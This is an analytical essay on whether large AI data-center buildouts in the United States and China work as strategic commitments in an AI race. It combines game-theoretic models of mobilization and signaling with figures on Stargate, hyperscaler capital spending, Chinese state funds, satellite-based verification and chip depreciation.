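### Mobilization as both a cost and an advantage

In 2005, Slantchev applied similar reasoning to armies. In his model, one state holds territory that a challenger wants. The holder decides how much to mobilize, and the challenger sees this and either gives up or mobilizes in turn. If the challenger mobilizes, each side can still back down before any fighting. Mobilizing is a sunk cost that also raises a side's chance of victory, which is roughly its share of the total forces mobilized.

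In one numerical example, the holder values the territory at 0.6, and a war would cost it 0.2 on top of mobilization. It knows that the challenger values the territory at 0.5. Before mobilizing, the holder would rather give up the territory, with a payoff of 0, than fight on the best terms available, with a payoff of −0.02. It mobilizes anyway, at a cost of 0.37. Giving up would now leave it with −0.37 and fighting with about −0.05, so it would fight. The challenger sees this and gives up at once.

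The holder now prefers to fight because it already has an army that would win about 86 percent of the time. Leaving aside the 0.37 spent on mobilizing, fighting is now worth 0.32 and giving up is worth nothing. Slantchev explains the change by saying that the cost of mobilizing has made it more expensive to capitulate, but that cost is part of both payoffs, so it can't explain the change.

Bluffing also becomes possible, unlike in Fearon's games. A resolved state has no reason to mobilize more than it takes to make the other side give up, and some less resolved states are also willing to mobilize that much. In a second numerical case, war is costly for the challenger, so the holder mobilizes only 0.07. Every challenger that values the territory at more than 0.33 then mobilizes 0.33, and the holder gives up.

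Challengers with values between 0.33 and 0.42 are bluffing, because they would back down if the holder resisted. The holder knows there is a 13 percent chance of a bluff. It still doesn't resist, because there is an 87 percent chance that the challenger would fight, and the challenger's troops have lowered the holder's odds of winning. A rival facing a large AI buildout might reason the same way. It could suspect that the builder has little appetite for a race and still decline to find out, because the chips would help the builder if it did race.

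A commitment can also be large enough to keep the builder from backing down but too small to deter the challenger. When the holder doesn't know how much the challenger wants the territory, and the challenger would lose little by fighting, the holder mobilizes 0.25 instead of 0.37. If the challenger turns out to value the territory at 0.5, neither side backs down and they go to war, even though each knows by then that the other means to fight. Across all possible challengers, the chance of war in this case is 19 percent.

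### The worked example with a data center

In the earlier example, racing costs A and B 20 each, and each wins half the time. Leading is worth 30 to B and to a low-resolve A, and 100 to a high-resolve A. Suppose A can now spend 12 on a data center that lowers its later cost of racing from 20 to 10.

If B contests the lead, a low-resolve A expects 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5 from racing and 0 from slowing down, so it races. Without the data center, it would have expected −5 from racing and slowed down. The 12 spent on the data center doesn't affect this choice, because A can't recover it either way. B can work out that both types of A will race, and racing is worth −5 to B, so B yields. A low-resolve A finishes with 30 − 12 = 18 and a high-resolve A with 88, and B has learned nothing about A's type.

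At even odds, A's average payoff is 53, which is higher than the 35 it got by sinking 30. It is lower than the 65 A got from a pledge with a penalty of 10, because A loses nothing to the penalty as long as B yields.

The data center costs 12 and saves only 10, so a government that expected a race in any case would not build it. Dixit's established firm does something similar when it builds 48 units instead of 45. If B could tell how much of a buildout exceeded A's own needs, it would know how much A had built to influence B, but companies' optimism makes that excess hard to judge.

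The commitment also depends on A having no better use for the data center than racing. If A could slow down and rent the same chips to ordinary customers for 8, a low-resolve A would prefer that to the 5 it expects from racing.

If B also builds on the same terms, its payoff from racing rises from −5 to 5, so it no longer yields. When A has low resolve, both players value leading at 30, and they race and each end with 5 − 12 = −7. The table shows the payoffs for this case, with A's first. It assumes that if neither builds, one of them yields and each is equally likely to lead.

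| | B doesn't build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't build | 15, 15 | 0, 18 |
| A builds | 18, 0 | −7, −7 |

Each player wants to be the only one to build. But if B sees that A has already built, B does better to yield and get 0 than to build and get −7. The bad outcome happens when both decide before either can see the other's choice. Slantchev notes the same danger in Chicken, where two drivers speed toward each other and crash if both commit to going straight at the same moment.

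When the two players decide at the same time, one equilibrium has each building with a probability of 30 percent. Both then build 9 percent of the time, and each player's expected payoff is 10.5. It would be 15 if neither could build, so the opportunity to commit makes both worse off.

### How the rival's stake changes its reply

So far capacity has only lowered the cost of racing. Suppose it also improves the odds of winning, as in Slantchev's model, so that the only player to build wins 70 percent of the time. After a low-resolve A builds, B can yield, race without a data center, or build its own and race at even odds.

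| B's choice after A builds | B values leading at 30 | B values leading at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0 | 0 |
| Race without building | −11 | −2 |
| Build and race | −7 | 8 |

A's data center deters a B that values leading at 30 but provokes a B that values leading at 60 into building its own. If A had built nothing, the B that values leading at 60 could have taken the lead from a low-resolve A without a race, and would not have needed a data center.

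B could also try to outbuild A. Suppose B can spend 24 on twice as much capacity, which gives it a 70 percent chance of winning while its later cost of racing stays at 10. A low-resolve A would then expect 0.3 × 30 − 10 = −1 from racing, so it would slow down after all. In Slantchev's terms, B has untied A's hands. If B values leading at 30, it would net 30 − 24 = 6. But a high-resolve A would still race, leaving B with −13. A's resolve therefore matters again, because the plan is worthwhile only if B thinks the chance of high resolve is below about 32 percent.

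### When a rival does less and when it does more

Economists call two players' actions strategic substitutes if more by one makes the other want to do less, and strategic complements if it makes the other want to do more. Ellison gives competition over quantities as the usual example of substitutes and competition over prices as that of complements. He calls an investment "tough" if it hurts the rival and "soft" if it helps. In 1984, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole combined the two distinctions in a table that shows whether a firm should invest more or less than it would if its rival couldn't see the investment.

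| | Tough investment | Soft investment |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic substitutes | More ("top dog") | Less ("lean and hungry") |
| Strategic complements | Less ("puppy dog") | More ("fat cat") |

The table's advice is for a firm whose rival will compete anyway, whereas a firm that can still keep its rival out should always look tough. The United States and China are already competing in AI, so the table fits their situation better, although it was written about firms. A data center built for racing is a tough investment. Building extra ones to influence the other side benefits a state if the other side responds by doing less. If the other side responds by doing more, even a state with no concern about safety gains by building less.

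The same rival can do both, depending on how much the other side has already spent. In Slantchev's model, if neither side gains by striking first, the best level of mobilization for a challenger that expects to fight is √(*mv*) − *m*, where *m* is what the other side has mobilized and *v* is what the challenger thinks the prize is worth. The table shows the result for two challengers.

| Other side's spending | Best reply if the prize is worth 100 | Best reply if the prize is worth 400 |
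|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 36 |
| 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 64 | 16 | 96 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

The challenger's best reply rises with the other side's spending until that spending reaches a quarter of what the prize is worth to the challenger, and then it falls. Spending 100 drives out a challenger that values the prize at 100, but draws the largest response from one that values it at 400. If competition in AI works roughly like this, a government that valued the lead at $4 trillion would keep raising its own spending as the other side's grew, until the other side had spent $1 trillion. Buildouts of hundreds of billions of dollars would therefore provoke such a government to spend more.

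### What pushes AI competition each way

Winner-take-all stakes mostly push a rival to do more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three AI laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each decides how much of its computing power to devote to research into more capable models. In the main case, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5, and each laboratory devotes 50 percent of its computing power to that research. The share falls to 8 percent if a head start matters half as much and rises to 95 percent, the model's limit, if it matters twice as much.

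Gan also finds that when one of *N* evenly matched laboratories slows down a little, the others slow down too if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each laboratory is worth without it. That multiple is three for three laboratories and zero for two, so a single rival always moves in the same direction. If two states competed on the same terms, small changes in their speed would be strategic complements.

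Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers the extreme case where coming second is worth almost nothing. A firm facing an uncertain, irreversible investment normally benefits from waiting to learn more, but here a firm that waits loses almost everything to its rival. The risk of catastrophe cancels out of the decision, because a firm suffers the catastrophe whether it or its rival causes it. This reasoning assumes that the rival will keep racing whatever the firm does. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a different result for players who choose before the race has begun. In their model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first.

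A firm's choice to race or stop can push its rival toward the same choice. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a rival's progress never lowers the proportional return to a firm's own progress. In the paper's main example it raises that return, because a firm level with its rival can still take a large share of the market, while a firm far ahead already has most of it and little left to gain. If the risk of disaster is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops. But if a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a long delay, both may race forever, because the first to stop would fall behind before the other noticed. A buildout that makes it harder for each side to believe in the other's restraint would have a similar effect.

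A rival's response may also depend on who is ahead. In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which the firm that is behind always races to catch up, while the leader may pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) behaved somewhat similarly, choosing the faster, less safe option more often when they were behind. A buildout that puts a rival behind could therefore make the rival speed up, even if the builder did not want to go faster.

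These models leave out the step Dixit's argument depends on, because neither lets a player build early to make its own later racing cheaper. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, development has no direct cost. Combining a commitment to build early with a shared risk of disaster is still an extrapolation.

Fast imitation makes a rival harder to discourage. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between AI models. The leading models lost half their revenue share within twelve weeks and 96 percent within a year, mostly to newer models from other companies. A laggard that can take customers so quickly has little reason to give up. But a lead that lasts only a few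 months is also worth less, so neither side should pay as much for it.

Market share on OpenRouter is a poor measure of national advantage, however. Its users switch models more readily than most customers, and total spending there grew so fast that a typical leading model still earned about as much a year later. Zhang and colleagues also estimate that the capability a developer carries into its next models loses value much more slowly, at roughly 40 to 50 percent a year. A rival might be unconcerned by a competitor's latest model but still worry about the experience that the competitor's engineers gain from a large buildout.

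A limited chip supply has the opposite effect. If both sides buy from the same few factories, each side's orders leave fewer chips for the other or raise their price, so the other builds less. Buildouts are then strategic substitutes, and ordering early can work as the "top dog" strategy Fudenberg and Tirole describe. The effect is weaker if the rival has its own supply. A state that can't buy abroad may even invest more in making chips at home, which would add to its capacity later.

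Falling costs weaken a commitment over time. In the first version of the example, B yielded after A built a data center, because building its own would have cost 12 and left it with −7. Before the cost of building, racing with a data center was worth 5 to B, so B will build as soon as one costs less than 5. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of using AI models of a given quality falls by about 70 percent a year. If the cost of capacity fell as fast, a data center that cost A 12 would cost B 3.6 a year later. B would then build one and race, for a net payoff of 1.4, and A would be left with −7 instead of the 18 it expected. Chips and buildings probably get cheaper more slowly, because part of the fall in the price of AI comes from better software. But better software also lets B do more with the capacity it already has.

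## How much has been spent, and by whom

Public figures for the American and Chinese buildouts often mix announced data centers with finished ones, but a data center doesn't make further AI development cheaper for its owner until it is finished. It therefore helps to sort projects into five stages: announcement by a company or government, signed contracts for land, power, chips or a lease, construction, operation, and payment. Payment can come before or after the other stages. A developer pays for concrete long before a building opens, while a tenant may still be paying rent twenty years later.

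### Stargate from announcement to operation

Work on Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, began before Trump announced the project in January 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, dates the start of construction to the second quarter of 2024 in its April survey, *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The developer, Crusoe, applied for a permit to build a gas power plant there five months before the announcement and had it six days later, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. This early spending can't be evidence of anything the companies or the president decided in January 2025.

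The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that the joint company had not yet completed a deal for any data center and had cut its near-term goal to one small site by the end of the year. Two months later, the partners named five more sites. According to OpenAI's *Five new Stargate sites*, three of them and a possible expansion near Abilene could deliver over 5.5 gigawatts, and a data center in Lordstown, Ohio, was on track to operate in 2026.

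By April 2026, Epoch AI had found cleared land at Lordstown but no large-scale data center construction. OpenAI had canceled the Abilene expansion in March to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900-megawatt site. This made little difference to a rival's count of American gigawatts, because one American company replaced another. But it gave a rival trying to judge whether OpenAI will carry out its plans a reason to discount anything still at the first two stages.

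Epoch AI's April survey counted seven American sites with more than 9 gigawatts planned. Only Abilene was operating, at 0.6 gigawatts, or about 6 percent of the total. Twelve days later, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts by 2029, adding more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days. The two figures are compatible because Epoch AI counted running equipment and OpenAI counted capacity it had secured. OpenAI also described itself as "ahead of schedule", but construction at Abilene appeared to be behind. Permits listed March as the completion date for the third and fourth buildings, and Cleanview found that they were still not online in June.

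Abilene has since caught up to roughly what the April survey projected for the finished campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site at 824 megawatts of IT power (power for the computers alone) on November 1, 2026, with computing capacity equal to about 1.02 million Nvidia H100 chips.

Most of the work at other sites lies ahead. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* listed that site as under construction in September, with completion expected in late 2028, and the state's land office had blocked a gas pipeline to it in March. In Shackelford County, Texas, the developer Vantage was well into construction by October, although its power supplier's permit covered less than half of what the campus needed. Thomas (2026) reported in *Texas Clears the Way* that Texas did not approve a gas plant of about 2.6 gigawatts for the site until November 19. Whoever paid for those buildings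 risked not having enough electricity to run them.

The largest addition came in August, when OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus at a former uranium processing plant in southern Ohio. OpenAI says the lease secures about 8 gigawatts of IT power, nearly ten times what Abilene has now. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the first 800 megawatts should come online in 2028 and that construction will run through 2032, almost four years after Trump's term ends. *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that OpenAI discussed revising the capacity it expects for 2027 after the November elections.

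| Stage | Stargate's position |
|---|---|
| Announced | $500 billion over four years (January 2025) |
| Contracted | More than 10 GW "secured" (April 2026), then a lease for about 8 GW of IT power in Ohio (August 2026) |
| Under construction | Six sites besides Abilene, with about 8 GW planned, one of them little more than cleared land (April 2026) |
| Operating | 0.6 GW including cooling (April 2026); 0.8 GW of IT power alone (November 2026), both at Abilene |
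| Paid for | An estimated $31 billion in capital costs at Abilene (November 2026), plus unknown sums at unfinished sites |

The $31 billion is about 6 percent of the headline figure, with nearly half of the four years gone. It is an outside estimate of what the buildings and chips cost, and some of it may be borrowed money the owners have not repaid.

OpenAI's partners are also paying for speed by building their own gas plants instead of waiting years for a grid connection. Cleanview reports that Crusoe's chief executive put the company's cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, compared with the usual $9 to $11 billion for a data center building without chips. Paying nearly double to finish sooner suggests impatience, but an OpenAI executive who told employees in 2026 that the company had a "structural advantage" in computing power was comparing it with Anthropic. By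 then, Amazon was already building a site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, using grid power. That site passed one gigawatt in March 2026, before OpenAI's site in Abilene did.

### What the large American companies spend

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta build mainly for themselves and their cloud customers. Their capital spending between January and September 2026 was more than $515 billion, according to quarterly results compiled in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is more in nine months than Stargate's backers announced for four years. The total excludes most of Stargate, because Oracle and SoftBank own the hardware at its seven sites.

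| Company | 2026 spending expected in January | Expected in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The October figures total between $720 and $740 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Including up to $88 billion from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns his AI company xAI, brings the total to as much as $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). For comparison, the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defense.

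These totals overstate spending on AI because they cover every kind of capital spending. Amazon also builds warehouses, for example, and its cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter. The totals also leave out money the companies have promised but not yet spent. At the end of September, Google's parent Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations, together more than five times its capital spending for the year. Those contracts cover equipment, inventory and energy, and Alphabet didn't break them down by how easily it could cancel them.

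The companies increasingly rely on money from outside their own earnings. Over the year to September, the four had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Partners will fund most of two Meta projects in Louisiana and Texas. Meta will invest 20 percent of the expected $41 billion and then rent the buildings.

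About two thirds of Google's technical investment in the third quarter went into servers and networking equipment, which Google expects to use for six years. The rest went into data centers, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. A finished building that a rival sees may still be standing in 2050, but most of the money went into machines that Google will need to replace in the early 2030s, so maintaining the same capacity will require new decisions to spend.

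### Why executives build ahead of demand

Executives justify this spending to shareholders as a way to make money. Andy Jassy, who runs Amazon, called it "a once in a lifetime opportunity" in October 2026. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years. Jassy conceded that spreading the investment over 25 years would have been more convenient. Meta told investors that its AI model Muse was expensive to run for now, but that it expected the model to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year and highly profitable after that.

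Building more than current customers need can also make commercial sense. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made the usual argument to analysts in July 2024, saying that investing too little was a much greater risk than investing too much. A company short of capacity loses customers to a competitor, whereas one with spare capacity can find other uses for it. NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* makes the same case for sites such as the Ohio campus, arguing that because many customers use NVIDIA chips, an owner can redeploy the capacity if the first tenant leaves.

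OpenAI describes a cycle in which more computing power leads to better models, more users, more revenue and then more computing power. In an April 2026 statement, it also wrote that countries and companies able to build computing capacity "will help shape the future of AI". That was the closest the statement came to the language of national competition, and the surrounding reasons were about customers and costs. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's third-quarter results.

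Executives have a strong incentive to stress profit when talking to shareholders, so their words don't rule out other motives. But the amounts spent are consistent with what they say. None of the four companies has told investors that it would keep spending without expecting a profit, which would be better evidence of resolve.

### The Chinese programs

China's central government is more directly involved in financing. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of the national chip fund, which has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for semiconductor companies. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder with about 17 percent, and six big state-owned banks together hold about a third. A national AI fund of roughly 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025, with the chip fund as one of its partners. Both funds buy stakes in companies, so neither sum is a budget for data centers.

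In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a draft Chinese plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centers. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of them, and domestic suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80 percent of the technology. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital. They also said discussions were at an early stage and the details could change.

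Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) notes that officials had already given this figure in January 2025, when they projected that new guidelines for data infrastructure would lead to total investment of around 2 trillion yuan over five years. A forecast of what everyone will invest is a weaker statement than a plan for the state to borrow the money. On July 31, 2026, a spokesperson for the state planning agency gave a higher figure of 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, relying "mainly on enterprise investment" (Xinhua, *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan*, 2026).

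The June and July accounts can both be right if the state plan is part of a larger total. Bloomberg's figure leaves out private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, and the planning agency may count China Mobile and China Telecom as enterprises even though the state controls them. Even so, 4 trillion yuan over five years is about $118 billion a year, or a sixth of what the four American companies expect to spend in 2026. The gap is wider among private companies. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the leading American firms outspent the four largest Chinese ones on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. Ma suggests that Chinese companies may spend less because they can rely on state-backed data centers.

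Some of Beijing's reasons for building data centers have little to do with the United States. Ma finds that the newest five-year energy plan treats computing as a source of electricity demand, to be connected directly to wind and solar farms. The biggest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where wind and solar farms produce more power than the grid can use. Computing is also one of six kinds of network, along with water supply and underground pipes, in a program that Xinhua presents as a way to expand domestic demand and steady economic growth.

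After Beijing launched a program in 2022 to move computing to western China, local governments rushed to build, and some AI centers used less than 30 percent of their capacity. Many had outdated or unreliable chips or were too small and scattered, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026). The government has reportedly now barred local authorities and state-owned firms from building small data centers and confined large ones to national hubs. The officials who built the idle centers expected growth and subsidies, so the losses reflect poor planning, even though they resemble the pure sunk cost in Fearon's model.

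### Horinger and Ulanqab

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one example of what China has finished. Workers began clearing land for it in October 2023, long before Stargate. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the first AI building was operating by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August, and a fourth is due in December. Huawei owns the chips, and Epoch AI estimates the cost so far at $6.4 billion.

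*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares the Horinger campus with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has more computing capacity than any other AI data center. It estimates Horinger's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of Colossus 2, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, and Cottier and Bye found only two others there likely to match or slightly exceed it. Comparing single sites can mislead if one country spreads its chips over more of them, but the United States also leads China in total spending.

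The second site, a campus called Galaxy in Ulanqab, belongs to Envision, a private company that makes wind turbines. Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues toured it in September for the research firm SemiAnalysis and described it in *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (2026). By then, Envision had delivered 120 of a planned 800 megawatts, within a year and at a fifth of American costs. It expects to finish by the end of 2027 and is building all four phases to order for two internet companies. Across the region, developers have announced 25 gigawatts, about 30 times Galaxy's planned capacity.

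Low construction costs don't make computing cheap in China. By Epoch AI's estimates, Horinger has cost about $79,000 for each H100-equivalent and Abilene about $31,000, because Huawei's chips do less computing with the same power. The comparison is rough, since both estimates work out to about $38 billion per gigawatt, which suggests that they may not fully reflect the low building costs that Tan and colleagues saw. Still, a rival that judged China's effort by spending alone would overestimate how much computing capacity China was buying.

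### Who loses if the investment fails

In the signaling models, spending reveals the resolve of whoever pays. Several parties share the cost of most of these programs, and few of those parties would decide whether a country slows down.

| Program | Who would lose first | Who else could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the large American companies | Their shareholders | Lenders and investors in leased buildings |
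| Stargate at Abilene | Oracle, which owns the chips | OpenAI's investors, including foreign funds |
| Ohio campus | SB Energy, a SoftBank unit | Nvidia, for a reported $105 billion at most |
| Chinese chip and AI funds | The finance ministry and state banks | Taxpayers |
| Five-year data center plan (draft) | Taxpayers, who would repay the bonds | State telecom companies and banks |
| Horinger and Galaxy | Huawei and Envision | Lenders, and Galaxy's two tenants |

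The Ohio lease has the most unusual terms. If OpenAI gives up the lease and SB Energy finds no other tenant, Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses. If SB Energy then has to sell the site, Nvidia would make up the difference in value, up to $105 billion. OpenAI could therefore choose to leave and Nvidia would bear much of the loss. The guarantee doesn't show Nvidia's resolve to race either, because it helps Nvidia sell chips, and the campus should eventually hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of them.

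The American government has very little money at stake in Stargate. OpenAI names the Department of Energy as a partner in the Ohio project but says that OpenAI will pay the energy and infrastructure costs specific to the project. SoftBank of Japan and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that was among Stargate's first investors, would lose more than the American government if the venture failed. A crash would hurt the government indirectly, by reducing tax revenue and the savings of millions of Americans who own technology shares. But the government didn't choose to take that risk to convince China of its resolve, and it would face the same risk if the companies had borrowed to build something unrelated to AI.

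China's draft plan is better evidence of a government's resolve, because the state would borrow the money itself. It would also be borrowing at a bad time. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that fixed investment fell 5.7 percent in the first half of 2026, and that 86 percent of listed Chinese banks earn less on their lending than the industry considers sustainable. Bloomberg concluded that the plan "underscores Beijing's resolve" because the government was spending less elsewhere. That inference is reasonable, but Beijing also has domestic reasons to build data centers, since construction could support a slumping economy and the finished centers could use surplus wind power.

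The United States is spending several times as much as China, but China's smaller program is better evidence of what a government wants. Even so, it is evidence of a willingness to pay for AI infrastructure, partly for use in hospitals and factories, and not necessarily for a race at the frontier.

### What an outsider can check

Large data centers are easy to find because their chips give off so much heat that they need rows of big cooling units, usually on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that these units are visible in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers combine the images with permits and company disclosures to estimate power, computing capacity and cost.

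At the Horinger campus, for example, Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units on four buildings and calculated that they could support 286 megawatts of IT power. Local reports put the area's server racks at about 76 percent full, which reduces the figure to about 216 megawatts, and one building wasn't running yet, which leaves 170. To tell whether a building was running, they looked for water vapor above the cooling towers and for the colored smears that moving fans produce in the images. They excluded a third group of buildings on the campus because it had far fewer cooling towers, although the shells were nearly identical, so counting buildings alone would have given the wrong figure.

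In the United States, a project often appears in public paperwork before it is visible in satellite images. Crusoe's gas permit became public five months before Stargate did. The Shackelford County permit lists 620 engines. Publicly traded companies must also report their spending, but OpenAI is still private, so its payments are harder to trace than Google's.

Careful estimates of a site's power capacity still differ. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that four buildings at Abilene were working and put the site at 0.6 gigawatts. Cleanview thought that only two were, and its comparison with New Carlisle implies about 0.2 gigawatts in March. For Colossus 2, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives 946 megawatts, while its *Data centers* gives 1,246, perhaps because Epoch AI updated one page later than the other.

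Nobody can count the chips in a data center from above. Cottier and Bye inferred the number at Horinger from estimates of Huawei's total sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after Huawei sells them. It is even harder to establish what the chips are doing, since training a new model and answering customers' questions produce the same heat. Outsiders know that OpenAI trained its model GPT-5.5 at Abilene because the company disclosed it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the American government can't know how China uses its computing power unless chip sellers and cloud companies have to identify their customers. Intelligence agencies may see more than independent researchers do, but they also have difficulty telling what general-purpose chips are being used for.

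The financial terms can be as hard to observe as the chips. A rival can photograph the Ohio campus, but it would need to read the lease to learn what OpenAI would pay to leave. Nvidia's promise to cover up to $105 billion and the funding of China's five-year plan both became public through unnamed sources, cited by the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg respectively.

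## What it would cost to stop

A company that slows frontier development can still use, rent out or sell its chips, so it loses only the difference between what the chips would have earned if it had not slowed down and what they earn instead. The larger that difference, the more strongly a finished data center commits its owner to racing.

### A one-gigawatt campus, part by part

Epoch AI estimates that a campus with one gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking equipment and $12 billion is for the building, cooling, power works and land. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports a similar total of $35 billion from the investment research firm Bernstein, and $50 to $60 billion from Nvidia. Costs are rising with newer chips. The chairman of Foxconn, which builds servers, estimates $47 billion per gigawatt for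 a data center using Nvidia's Vera Rubin, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

In Bernstein's breakdown, generators, transformers and backup power supplies make up about 15 percent of the total, or roughly $5 billion. Subtracting that from Epoch AI's $12 billion leaves about $7 billion for the building, cooling and land.

| Part | Cost | Useful life | Other uses and resale |
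|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $26 billion | Five or six years in most companies' accounts | Serving existing models; a thin resale market |
| Power equipment | About $5 billion | Probably similar to the building's | Other developers are short of it |
| Building and cooling | Most of the remaining $7 billion | About 20 years | Another AI tenant; little else needs so much cooling |
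| Land | The rest | Doesn't wear out | Valuable to other developers if it has a power connection |

*AI's Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (Shaping Tomorrow, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs for the 20-year life of buildings. A site with power is easy to transfer to another company while demand is high. For example, Microsoft took over the land next to OpenAI's campus in Abilene.

Used chips have also held their price recently. The dealer Barkr publishes an index that compares prices for the same chip models over time, and in March 2026 it was 18 percent higher than in July 2024. But the price of any particular chip is hard to predict. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, found refurbished Nvidia A100 chips on sale for about $7,800, while a commenter on Reddit reported used ones going for $2,000 to $4,000. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warns that so few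 AI chips change hands that shortages and gluts move the price a lot. One company could sell its chips during a shortage, but if all of a country's laboratories tried to sell in the same month, they would get much less.

### How fast the outlay runs down

Accountants spread the cost of a machine over the years they expect a company to use it. A $40,000 chip costs $10,000 a year if it lasts four years and $5,000 a year if it lasts eight. The amount they haven't yet charged roughly measures how much of the original outlay the owner still has at stake.

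The table applies two depreciation schedules to the $38 billion campus. The chips and other computing equipment lose value evenly over six years in the first, as many companies assume, and over three years in the second, as critics suggest. Both schedules spread the other $12 billion over 20 years, which slightly overstates the loss because land doesn't wear out.

| Time since opening | Still at stake if chips last six years | Still at stake if chips last three years |
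|---|---|---|
| One year | $33.1 billion (87%) | $28.7 billion (76%) |
| Three years | $23.2 billion (61%) | $10.2 billion (27%) |
| Five years | $13.3 billion (35%) | $9.0 billion (24%) |

Half the outlay is gone after almost four years on the first schedule and about two on the second. The rest overstates how much of the outlay the owner would lose by slowing down, because the equipment would still have other uses. But it leaves out future profits, which could be larger.

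### The dispute over how long chips last

In late 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, accused the large technology companies of overstating the useful life of their equipment to inflate their profits. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argued that AI chips become obsolete in two or three years. According to the National Law Review, Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because that is how long they find them useful.

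In early 2025, Amazon cut the assumed useful life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, and took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it retired early and related costs. In the same reporting season, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, doesn't consider the difference evidence of manipulation, since two companies with different replacement plans can reasonably expect to use the same machine for different periods. But equipment life greatly affects annual cost. In a cost model by Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt data center costs about $7 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts seven years, and $13 billion if it lasts three.

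*Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that heat and electrical stress wear chips out, and that newer chips make older ones uneconomic even if they still work. It estimates that their useful life is about half the period over which companies depreciate them.

The evidence mostly contradicts the claim that AI chips wear out quickly. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites a research cluster with 448 A100 chips, observed for about two and a half years, and 608 newer H100s, observed for under five months. Technicians replaced six chips in all. Google Cloud was still renting out one older Nvidia model nine years after the chip's launch.

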